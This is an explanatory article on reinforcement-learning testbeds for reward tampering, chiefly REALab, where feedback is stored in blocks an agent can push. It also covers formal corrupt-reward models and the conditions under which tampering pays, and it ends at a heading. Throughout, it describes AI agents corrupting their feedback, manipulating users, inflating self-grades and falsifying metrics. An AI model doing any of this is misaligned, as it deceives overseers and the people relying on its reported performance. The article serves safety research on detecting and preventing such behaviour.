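# Testbeds where agents can physically tamper with their reward channel

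## What reward tampering is and why ordinary simulators cannot show it

Reward tampering occurs when a program alters the signal it learns from, so that the signal no longer reflects how well the program does its task. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Theorists have discussed it since at least the early 2000s. Experiments came later, partly because the simulators researchers normally use for training give the program no way to alter the signal. A few testbeds now put the signal inside the simulated world, where the program can reach it.

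A reinforcement-learning problem has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of the rewards over one run of the task (an episode) is its return. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drinks cans. The state is the robot's battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the charge is low, go back to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, but if the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and the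 reward is −3. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so a good policy has to weigh collecting more cans against the risk of needing a rescue.

Sutton and Barto do not need to explain how the count of cans reaches the robot. A real robot would need something like a sensor in its bin, and if it could trip that sensor with its own gripper, it could collect reward without collecting cans.

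### The secure-feedback assumption

The textbook excludes reward tampering by definition. The reward computation defines the task, so it "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes a testbed built at DeepMind, calls this the secure feedback assumption, the assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, meaning the designer's own score for the intended task.

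Standard simulation software is written so that the agent cannot tamper with its reward. Gymnasium is an open-source library and the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, long the usual interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a function called step, which takes the agent's action *a* in state *s*, draws the next state *s′*, and returns a new observation and the reward *r = R(s, a, s′)*. The agent can raise or lower its reward by influencing *s′*, as intended. But *R* is not an object in the simulated world, and no simulated device or person carries the reward from *R* to the learning algorithm, so the agent has no way to alter the reward after it is computed.

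An ordinary simulator cannot test whether an agent would tamper with its reward, because it gives the agent no means of doing so. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that whether a system tampers depends on both its capability and its incentives. In an ordinary simulator, an algorithm that would tamper at the first opportunity can behave exactly like one that would not, so the absence of tampering doesn't show which one the experimenters have.

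Experimenters can write an opportunity for tampering into the reward code by hand. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) does this with Reacher, a standard simulated robot arm that normally earns more reward the closer its tip is to a target and the less effort its joints use. The modified version adds a bonus of 50 whenever the tip stays inside a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps, as though the arm were holding down a button that changes its reward function. This is a simple way to test a defence, but the bonus is an ordinary term in *R* and the agent receives it exactly as *R* computes it, so it counts as tampering only because the experimenters say it does. It is also the only kind of tampering they thought to include. Kumar and colleagues wanted the opportunities for tampering in REALab to come from the same physics as everything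 else in the world, so they store the reward in blocks that the agent can push around.

The assumption that an agent cannot tamper with its reward looks much weaker outside simulators. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) observes that any description of a task has some physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in a person's head. An agent that acts in the same physical world may be able to change either one.

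Kumar and colleagues illustrate the point with an automated personal assistant meant to be useful to its user. The natural way to train it is to ask the user at intervals how satisfied they are and adjust the assistant to raise the ratings. The ratings can rise because the assistant gets better at doing what the user wants, or because the user changes. If the assistant steers the user towards addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings rise, although the user would not have endorsed this at the start. Uesato and colleagues mention subtler versions, in which the user drifts towards a habit of giving high ratings or towards preferences that a few simple rules can describe. In these cases the rating form works and the user fills it in honestly, but the user has changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore define the true reward in this case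 as the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation.

Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendation algorithms changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. They also concede that most large studies of political polarisation have found only mild effects from such algorithms, with some increasing polarisation and others reducing it. Together, these findings are decent evidence that software can change people's stated preferences, but not that a system trained on ratings would learn to do this and keep doing it.

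The assumption does hold in some settings. A robot that works in a room well away from the machines that calculate its reward has, for practical purposes, a secure signal. A system that learns only from data gathered beforehand has little or no chance to interfere with its reward. Kumar and colleagues expect important applications to resemble these cases less and less, especially where people have to give feedback to a system that is already acting. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That description is now out of date. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies of agents that disabled assertions, leaked labels or falsified intermediate metrics in their task sandboxes.

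### Badly chosen signals and altered signals

A learning signal can mislead because the designer chose it badly or because something altered it before it reached the agent. Reward gaming means scoring well on a badly chosen reward that arrives unaltered. Reward tampering is behaviour that makes the feedback the agent observes differ from the feedback the supervisor sent.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate gaming with a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raises the bottom face without any stacking. The designers had specified the wrong reward, but it reached the agent unaltered.

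Kumar and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of tampering. An AI system runs most of a trading firm, and its reward is the firm's net profit. This is a sound choice of reward because the owners care about profit. The system then discovers how to subtly change the function that computes net profit, and the function starts to return figures that are too high. The firm loses a great deal of money before anyone notices.

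The same system can both game its reward and tamper with it. Kumar and colleagues also imagine an AI economist that learns from indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. Any such list is likely to miss something that matters, and the agent is gaming the list if it sacrifices whatever the list omits. It is tampering if it influences how the unemployment survey works, so that the reported rate falls while the real one does not.

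The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Africa and Ting (2025) argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that gaming calls for a better specification of the reward, while manipulation of the measurement calls for an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals. A more careful Lego reward would not stop a system from overwriting the number afterwards, and even a secure channel would have delivered the faulty Lego reward unchanged.

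Writers use these terms inconsistently. Africa and Ting treat wireheading, their word for manipulating the measurement, as one kind of reward hacking. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) groups two different tasks under reward gaming. In one, a boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and it can shuttle back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the track. In the other, an agent that should water tomatoes can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Only the bucket changes what the agent observes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary fuzzy.

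Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the evaluator believed it had. Whether this is gaming or tampering depends on where the reward signal begins. If it begins with the evaluator's verdict, this is gaming, because the verdict was mistaken but arrived intact. If it begins with the scene the evaluator was supposed to see, this is tampering, because the hand corrupted the signal. Everitt and colleagues would probably call it tampering, since they think people would intuitively use that word for holding a picture up in front of a camera.

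REALab avoids most of these arguments by keeping what Kumar and colleagues call the accurate feedback assumption, that the feedback the designer supplies represents what the designer wants. It drops only the assumption that this feedback reaches the agent uncorrupted. So when a REALab agent earns high observed reward but does the task badly, a badly chosen reward cannot be the explanation.

### Why a testbed has to split reward in two

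In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward both measures how well a policy performs the task and provides the signal from which the agent learns. One number can serve both purposes as long as nothing can interfere with it. If the can-collecting robot learns to trip its own sensor, the sensor might report forty cans when the bin holds two. Experimenters who plot only the sensor's readings would conclude that this is the best robot they have trained. To see the failure, they need a second count, obtained in a way the robot cannot interfere with.

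A tampering testbed therefore separates the true reward from the feedback. The true reward is the designer's score for the intended task. The program computes it from the underlying state of the simulation, uses it only for evaluation, and never shows it to the agent. Its sum over an episode is the true return. Feedback is whatever the agent learns from, which can be a reward, a demonstration of what to do, or a judgement on a proposed action. It has to travel through the simulated world, where it may change.

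In Kumar and colleagues' setup, an environment designer sets the task and the true reward. An agent designer, who knows the true reward, chooses any combination of feedback and learning algorithm to try to get the highest true return. Even if the agent designer sends the true reward as feedback, the number that arrives can differ from the number sent. The corrupt feedback Markov decision process, the formal model behind REALab, represents this difference.

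This division of labour also answers a common objection, that an agent which seizes its reward has only done what it was built to do. In an online post that shared drafts of the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues wrote that the reply "but the agent maximized its given reward function" typically assumes the wrong framing. If the signal is only the designer's way of conveying the task, an agent that tampers with it has failed at the task despite its high observed reward, and the designer has picked a training method that does not work when the agent interferes with the signal.

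*AI Safety Gridworlds* had already given each environment both a visible reward and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want from the agent (DeepMind, 2017). Leike and colleagues admit that this can seem unfair, since the agent never observes the function used to evaluate it. Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the training signal, which the gridworld environments fix in advance. It is then unclear how an agent trained to maximise one function should learn to maximise a different one. In REALab the agent designer can choose another kind of feedback, so the challenge has at least some possible solutions.

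A simulated testbed can easily compute the second score because it can read the true state of its world at every step. In the trading-firm example, the owners could expose the tampering by regularly selling every asset for cash, and a firm that believes it holds $1 million might find that it can raise only $10. The owners do not do this because regular liquidation is expensive.

### Where the idea came from

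The older name, wireheading, goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. According to a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its own reward channel. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, challenged the usual assumption that agents exist outside their environment. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to control what its senses receive from the world. They considered four idealised agents. Those that seek reward, goals or correct predictions all end up using the box, and only the one that seeks knowledge does not use it consistently. With rewards between 0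 and 1, the reward-seeker starts using the box when its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), if not sooner, where *r̄* is the average reward it expects without the box. For *r̄* = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

All of this was theoretical. The 2017 tomato task implemented the delusion box as an environment where a real learning algorithm could run. Researchers still use the suite it belongs to, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports tests on five of its environments. REALab followed in 2020. Its design draws heavily on Botworld, a 2014 platform by Soares and Fallenstein in which agents and their surroundings consist of the same few primitives. Botworld agents were programs written in a small custom language, but REALab's creators, Kumar and colleagues, wanted a world in which ordinary deep reinforcement learning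 would run. They took a rigid-body physics simulator and removed its reward channel.

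## How REALab stores the reward in movable blocks

REALab was built in Unity, a commercial game engine that DeepMind also used for many of its other training environments. DeepMind (2020) explained that its older platform, DeepMind Lab, was excellent for teaching agents to navigate but poor for teaching them how objects move and interact. REALab needs objects that behave plausibly when an agent bumps into them, because agents tamper with the reward by moving them.

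*Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setup of a Unity environment at DeepMind, which includes a reward channel. The agent controls an avatar, a body with sensors, such as a camera, and actuators, such as a control for moving forwards and back. A separate piece of software, the task, calculates the reward and supplies it as one number per step.

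REALab gives the agent an avatar but doesn't give it a reward number directly. The agent sees 3D rooms in first person, with gates and apples, and has a limited time to collect the apples. Uesato and colleagues compare the tasks to those in DMLab-30, a standard set built in DeepMind Lab. Some of the objects in the room are blocks that hold the agent's feedback, and the agent can push them like any other object.

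When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared their drafts online, they called REALab their "internal platform" and said they had found it a useful mental model. Readers can use it as a mental model without access to the software, since the design is simple enough to understand from a written description.

### Registers, meters and feedback providers

A register is a physical object that stores a value in its position or orientation. Writing to a register moves the object, and reading it means measuring that position or orientation. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the work in his *Alignment Newsletter*, compares this to an automated assistant that writes its user's ratings to a file and learns from the file. The assistant can raise its score by rewriting the file. A register plays the same role as the file in a world where the agent can only push things.

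The values come from a feedback provider, the program that stands in for the supervisor. It might write the true reward into a register, a score for a proposed action, or a whole number encoding the action an expert would have taken. The agent can alter the objects that the program writes to, but not the program itself.

To give sensible feedback, the provider has to know what is happening in the world, such as whether the agent has just earned a reward. It gets this information from meters, which only feedback providers can read. If the agent could read a meter showing the true reward, it would again have a secure channel, and its designer could ignore the registers.

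At each step, the agent also sends the provider a query, which is the question it wants the supervisor to answer. For an agent that learns from ordinary rewards, the query is the action it is taking, and the answer is the reward for that action. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents that ask about a different action from the one they take. They passed these queries to the provider through a query register, the same sort of object that carries the answer. If the agent knocked that register out of place, the provider might judge an action the agent had not asked about.

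### One time step

A single step in REALab runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the room and chooses an action and a query.
2. The feedback provider takes the query, consults its meters and computes the feedback.
3. The provider writes the feedback into a register, which puts the register's parts in the matching positions.
4. The simulator carries out the agent's action and runs the physics, and anything the agent pushes moves.
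5. The agent's learning algorithm reads the register and receives whatever value it now holds.

In Uesato and colleagues' notation, the provider sends the feedback *D* = *δ*(*s*, *k*) for query *k* in state *s*. The agent observes *D̃* = *c*(*s′*, *k*, *D*), where *s′* is the state after the action and the corruption function *c* maps the feedback sent to the feedback observed. If the agent leaves the register alone, *D̃* equals *D* apart from slight noise in the physics.

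Tampering is possible in REALab because the environment simulates physics between computing the feedback and delivering it. The provider may judge an action correctly, but the same action may then move the block that stores that judgement.

The time between writing and reading the register need not be short. Unity approximates continuous time with a series of frames, which Ward and colleagues set 33 milliseconds apart by default. They note that an agent need not observe every frame. In one of their construction tasks, the agent places a block and the simulator then runs until a rolling ball stops, so a single action and observation cover many frames. If a designer lets the simulator run longer between writing and reading, a single action can change the register more.

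### The two-block register

For their experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a register made of a base block and an offset block. A read gives the distance between the blocks. A write places the offset block at the right distance from the base block's *original* position, so interfering with the base block has quite different effects from interfering with the offset block.

For example, the base block might sit at 0 on a straight line. To write the value 3, the provider places the offset block at 3, and the agent reads the distance between the blocks as 3. The agent then interferes with the offset block (step 2) and later with the base block (step 4).

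| Step | Value written | What the agent does | Base block at reading | Offset block at reading | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | touches neither block | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | pushes the offset block 5 units outwards | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | touches neither block | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | pushes the base block 5 units the other way | −5 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | touches neither block | −5 | 3 | 8 |
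| 6 | 1 | touches neither block | −5 | 1 | 6 |

Pushing the offset block falsifies only one reading, because the provider puts the block back in its correct position at the next write. No write moves the base block back, so pushing it falsifies every later reading. The provider keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position, which makes each reading 5 too high. By step 6, the agent has not touched anything for two steps, yet it still reads 6 when the provider sent 1.

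An agent that maximises the sum of its readings therefore gains much more by pushing the base block. If 100 steps remain, pushing it 5 units once adds 500 to the observed return. To get the same from the offset block, the agent would have to push it again at every step.

The effect of a displaced base block also depends on the type of feedback in the register. If the register holds rewards or scores, adding 5 to every value leaves the differences between actions intact, so an algorithm that relies only on those differences can still learn something. Displacement is more harmful with demonstrations. If the code for the expert's action is 3 and the agent reads 8, it receives the wrong action or a code that corresponds to no action. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem because random movements early in training often knocked a register out of place for the rest of an episode. They attributed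 the weak results of their imitation agents with embedded feedback largely to their register design.

The damage ends with the episode, because simulators typically reset the world at the start of each new one, which puts the base block back. Shah points out that many realistic cases would have no such reset. An assistant that had rewritten the file of user ratings might go on learning from the false file indefinitely. Moving the base block therefore models lasting corruption only within a single episode.

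### The Unlock Door task

Most of the REALab experiments use a task called Unlock Door, which the agent could be doing instead of tampering. The agent starts with access to a large room that contains small apples, each worth a true reward of 1. A large apple worth 10 lies in another room behind a locked door. The door unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode.

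The best strategy is to gather the small apples first, then stand on the sensor, go through the door and take the large apple, which ends the episode. If the room has five small apples, an agent that follows this plan earns 15, while one that heads straight for the large apple earns 10. An agent that never finds out what the sensor does can earn at most 5.

Standing on the sensor earns nothing by itself, so an agent that cared only about its next reward would have no reason to go there. An agent that learns from ordinary rewards has to credit the sensor for an apple it will collect later. The same ability makes a detour to the register look worthwhile, even though walking to a block earns nothing until the agent pushes it.

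Tampering can even give the agent a reason to avoid the large apple. If the agent has pushed the base block 5 units, as in the table, the observed reward is at least 5 at every step. Taking the large apple gives an observed reward of 15 and ends the episode, while leaving it gives 5 at this step and at every remaining step. If more than two further steps remain, the agent collects more observed reward by never opening the door, even though the true return counts only apples.

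### What each designer decides

The experiment includes rules about what the environment designer and the agent designer may do. The environment designer sets the true reward. They also build the rooms, decide what the agent's actions do and supply the registers, which together determine how feedback can go wrong. The agent designer cannot make the blocks heavier or move them to a locked cupboard, which would be the obvious fix in a real building.

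The agent designer chooses the feedback and learning algorithm, including the program that computes the feedback and the queries the agent sends. By default, the designer sends the true reward and trains a standard algorithm on it, but the feedback could instead be scores that already account for the long-term consequences of proposed actions.

The agent designer may put knowledge of the task into the feedback provider but not into the agent. In Unlock Door, for example, the provider may contain a program that knows the sensor is worth visiting once the small apples are gone, but the agent may not. Otherwise, the designer could write the best strategy into the agent, which would carry it out and ignore the registers. The experiment would then not test whether the training method can communicate a task through a channel that the agent can disturb.

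As the rule allows, Uesato and colleagues put a neural network inside the feedback provider for several of their agents. They had already trained this network on a version of the task with secure access to the true reward, and it scores whatever action the agent queries. Copying the network into the agent would have solved Unlock Door without any further learning. Inside the provider, it simulates a supervisor who can recognise good behaviour, and the agent still has to learn from the supervisor's answers through the blocks.

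The provider may also contain knowledge about tampering. Uesato and colleagues gave it this knowledge in a simpler task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent gathers good objects and avoids bad ones. They used access to both the true and the observed reward to train the scoring network with a penalty for tampering. They left the penalty out of Unlock Door because they think real supervisors will often fail to recognise tampering. In REALab, any penalty also reaches the agent through the same register that the agent may be holding. When Uesato and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the ordinary reward, they also had the detector end the episode, so that the agent could not keep tampering and outweigh the penalty with more reward.

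One reader of the draft papers liked the idea of putting feedback into the world but was uneasy about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is", which is a fair description of the provider. REALab keeps the assumption of accurate feedback, so a training method can do well there and still fail with a supervisor who is often mistaken.

### Leaving the corruption to physics

Writing an explicit tampering rule would have been less work than simulating registers. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* uses such rules. Besides the robot arm with a hidden button, its experiments include a simulated four-legged robot that receives a bonus when it moves forward fast with high contact forces, as though the jolts had overloaded its motion sensor. A two-legged runner receives a bonus when it moves fast with its front end low, which imitates a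 failing optical sensor. In each case the experimenters chose the fault, the conditions that trigger it and the reward it gives.

Kumar and colleagues wrote no rule for REALab that specifies how an agent can tamper with its reward. An agent can nudge, throw or carry a block, or shift both blocks a little at a time, and nobody had to think of these options beforehand. If a designer gave the agent a new ability, such as a stronger grip, the ways of tampering would change without anyone editing the reward code.

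This is closer to how the problem would arise outside a simulator, because the engineers who build a rating form or an accounting system do not install a button that corrupts it. A scripted button can test whether an agent will press it, but it is much worse at showing whether an agent will find a route that the designers overlooked.

One drawback of relying on physics is that an agent can corrupt its feedback by accident, for example by walking into a block on the way to an apple. With a script, experimenters can keep such accidents rare. In the robot tasks above, the triggering conditions were so specific that random movement was unlikely to meet them, so the experimenters had clean data for pretraining. Uesato and colleagues could not keep accidents rare this way. They also could not write down the corruption function in advance, as designers of a scripted testbed can, so they had to reason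 about REALab's physics using theorems that assume a simpler setting.

DeepMind deliberately gave agents in REALab the opportunity to tamper. It encoded the reward as the distance between blocks, chose blocks light enough to move, and put them where the agent could reach them. The physics leaves open how an agent tampers and what it gets for doing so.

### Blocks as a model of a changed supervisor

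A block is an odd stand-in for a person. The personal assistant could raise its ratings by changing its user, but the feedback provider in REALab never changes in this way, so the testbed may cover tampering with instruments but not manipulation of people.

Kumar and colleagues argue that moving a block can represent both manipulating the user and tampering with the recorded reward, because the assistant's true reward depends on the user's preferences before any manipulation. The provider can therefore represent the user before manipulation, who would have given the assistant a 3. If the assistant steers the user towards something easier to satisfy, the user gives it an 8. If the assistant moves a block instead, the user still gives a 3, but the register reads 8. The learning algorithm receives an 8 either way, though the assistant deserves only a 3. An algorithm that receives only the numbers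 cannot tell these cases apart, so a method that favours one will also favour the other.

On this reading, moving the offset block is like catching the user in a good mood that passes before the next question, while moving the base block is like a lasting change in the user's taste, which affects every later rating.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between ways an agent might tamper with the implemented reward function, which takes in information about the state and outputs the number the agent maximises. The agent might interfere with the function directly, or it might influence the process by which people train and update it, which they call feedback tampering. In one of their examples, an agent discovers that it can design the next update itself and replaces the function with one that always gives the maximum. REALab does not separate these cases, since every kind of interference shows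 up as a gap between the value written and the value read. That is enough for testing whether a training method gives an agent a reason to interfere, but it would not help much in deciding which part of a real system to protect.

The analogy is weakest when the change in a supervisor's feedback depends on the question. The displaced base block in the table adds 5 to the score for any action the agent might ask about, which makes it a reasonable model of a user who has started rating everything more generously. It doesn't capture the more selective effect of what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that a good assistant should be persuading people.

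## When tampering pays: the formal models

In REALab, pushing the base block 5 units adds 5 to every later reading. Whether a learning algorithm ends up pushing the block depends on what the agent gives up by doing so, and a formal model can state that trade-off exactly. REALab's model builds on the one in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper adds a single function to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent and its environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

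### Corrupt rewards

A corrupt reward Markov decision process has states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another, as usual. It also has a true reward *R*(*s*) for each state, between 0 and 1, and a corruption function *C* that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes:

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)).

The subscript means the corruption can differ from state to state. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C* turns every true reward into 1, and everywhere else it leaves the reward unchanged.

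The definition covers reward gaming as well as tampering. An example of reward gaming is a boat that circles a lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race. The mathematics is the same whether the wrong reward comes from a bad specification or a broken sensor.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with a policy that knows exactly which world it is in. When the agent knows nothing about how rewards go wrong, any true reward function might be paired with any corruption function. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

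The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − *R*(*s*), and the corruption function flips this reward back before applying the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. But every step that earns a true reward of 0.8 in one world earns 0.2 in the other.

Suppose the best policy in the original world earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 10. The worst policy in the original world is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns 90. An agent that earns 80 in the original world falls 10 short of the best policy there. In the mirror world it earns 20 and falls 70 short. Whatever the agent does, the two shortfalls add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

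The robot in the shower cannot tell whether the shower reward is false and it should be baking cakes, or the cake reward is false and the shower reward is right. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because a model that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to specify precisely which kinds of corruption are possible.

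Two natural agents fail in the worst case even under assumptions that make the problem much easier. Some states are known to be safe, and only a few of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. One agent maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward purely as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. With *n* risky states, each agent can lose 1 − 1/*n* of reward per step in the long run, which for 25 risky states is 0.96 out of a possible 1.

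The agent that only weighs evidence fails in a more instructive way, because it does not seek high readings for their own sake. After exploring, it settles in the state whose reading best indicates a high true reward. But in another possible world with exactly the same readings, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward of all. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state.

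One solution is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and rewards are either 0 or 1. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the agent can read both rewards from both states and gets (0, 1) each time, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, so (0, 1) must be right. In general, with at most *q* corrupt states, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a safe state, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than 2*q* states. The decoupled approval algorithms that Uesato and colleagues later tested in REALab build on this idea.

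### A simulation with one corrupt tile

When no such cross-check is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest using a quantilising agent instead of one that maximises observed reward. A quantilising agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward is above a threshold *δ*, picks one at random and stays there. If corrupt states are rare among the high-reward ones, the agent will probably pick an uncorrupted one. Under the easy conditions above, with 0.1% of states corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 per step in the long run.

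They tried this in a gridworld with 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The plain version took the action with the highest estimate, but moved at random 10% of the time. The softmax version chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimates. The table shows average reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

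| Agent | Observed, 1 goal tile | True, 1 goal tile | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, *δ* = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, *δ* = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, regardless of the number of goal tiles. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned about eighty times as much true reward. Its results varied a lot because in some runs it picked the corrupt tile and stayed there.

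The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile pass either threshold, so picking between them at random would earn about 0.45 on average. The agent with *δ* = 0.8 earned 0.049, so it seems to have landed on the corrupt tile far more often than the simple rule implies. The simulation therefore supports quantilising when good states clearly outnumber corrupt ones, but gives little reason to use it otherwise.

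The corrupt tile in this gridworld also had a fixed location and a scripted reading. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's own actions change the corruption, for example by building a delusion box around itself.

### From rewards to any feedback

A corrupt reward process can only describe agents that learn from rewards. Kumar and colleagues wanted to cover demonstrations and judgements too, and to let the agent ask questions. Their corrupt feedback Markov decision process is a tuple (*S*, *A*, *D*, *K*, *p*, *f*, *r*, *γ*, *c*). As is standard, *p* gives the probabilities of the starting states, *f* gives the probabilities of moving between states, and the discount *γ*, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The table defines the other symbols, using their example of the automated personal assistant.

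| Symbol | Meaning | For the personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | states | the state of the world, including the user's state of mind |
| *A* | actions | moving the cursor, sending text to an application |
| *r* | true reward function | the user's satisfaction, by their preferences before any manipulation |
| *K* | possible queries | anything the assistant could ask, including about actions it has not taken |
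| *D* | possible feedback | the user's answers, such as a rating |
| *c* | corruption function | the gap between what the user reports and those original preferences |

As in REALab, the feedback function *δ* answers each query, and *c* acts on the answer before the agent observes it. The tuple leaves out *δ* because the agent designer chooses it.

Kumar and colleagues use REALab, rather than this tuple, as their main model of tampering. A state in the tuple has no internal structure, so whoever writes down *c* has to decide by hand which feedback goes wrong and when. This is difficult because the answer can depend on the kind of feedback. For example, inaccurate news may lead a supervisor to approve of things they would otherwise reject, while their bank balance stays accurate. In REALab, the physics determines which feedback goes wrong and when. The tuple also assumes that the feedback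 function receives the true state, whereas in REALab the agent can corrupt the meter readings that the feedback provider relies on.

### The price at which tampering wins

The impossibility result carries over to general feedback. If *c* replaces every answer with the same constant, for example, the agent learns nothing. Uesato and colleagues therefore study a narrow class that they call additive, query-independent corruption:

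*c*(*s*, *k*, *d*) = *d* + *c*ₛ.

Each state *s* has a fixed offset *c*ₛ, which the environment adds to the supervisor's feedback *d* regardless of the query *k*. A button that raises the agent's score by 10 fits this description, and so does REALab's displaced base block, which has an offset of 5. An assistant that persuades its user to approve of persuasion does not, because the offset then depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings, but they use it partly because it simplifies the analysis and partly because standard algorithms already fail under it.

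Consider an agent that learns from approval, meaning feedback that scores an action with its long-term consequences already counted. It should therefore choose each action for its immediate score. Suppose it asks about the action *a* that it takes in state *s*. The supervisor sends *δ*(*s*, *a*), the action leads to a new state *s′*, and the agent observes

*δ*(*s*, *a*) + *c*ₛ′.

A learning algorithm that maximises the average signal it receives will settle on the action with the highest sum of true approval and expected corruption. The algorithm is working correctly on that signal, but the designer wanted it to maximise only true approval.

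In a simple example, an agent can work on its task, which has an approval of 3, or tamper by going near the register, which has an approval of 1. Tampering therefore lowers approval by 2. The agent ends up in the corrupt state 10% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it tampers, a difference of 0.5. The offset in the corrupt state is *L*.

- Working gives an expected observed approval of 3 + 0.1*L*.
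- Tampering gives 1 + 0.6*L*.

Tampering is the optimal action when the offset *L* is greater than the approval lost divided by the increase in the chance of corruption. Here that threshold is 2/0.5 = 4. With an offset of 3, working yields 3.3 and tampering 2.8. With an offset of 5, working yields 3.5 and tampering 4.

A designer can make tampering less likely to pay by raising the threshold in this formula. If barriers around the register cut the difference in probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the threshold rises from 4 to 200. Multiplying all approval scores by 10 instead raises it from 4 to 40. Neither change helps if the agent can make the offset as large as it likes, and an agent that can carry a block across a room can make it quite large.

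The threshold falls when the agent also counts future feedback and the corruption lasts. With a discount of 0.9, an offset *L* that persists indefinitely adds *L* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10*L*, to the discounted return. If the two actions are otherwise the same as before and the agent has no later chance to tamper, tampering is optimal for any offset above 0.4.

Africa and Ting remove the threshold by making stronger assumptions. Observed reward lies between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent can tamper for an expected observed reward of 1, while task actions yield at most some number *r* below 1. Tampering is then strictly better in every state, whatever the discount. An agent that tampers at every step gets the maximum possible total, and one that takes a task action even once loses at least 1 − *r* at that step and can't make it up later.

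They apply this to a language model that writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward. The model can always give itself the top grade of 1, so it always earns less reward by grading imperfect work honestly. But it can give a good answer that grade as easily as a bad one, so the argument predicts inflated grades and leaves open whether the answers get worse.

### Tampering as an instrumental goal

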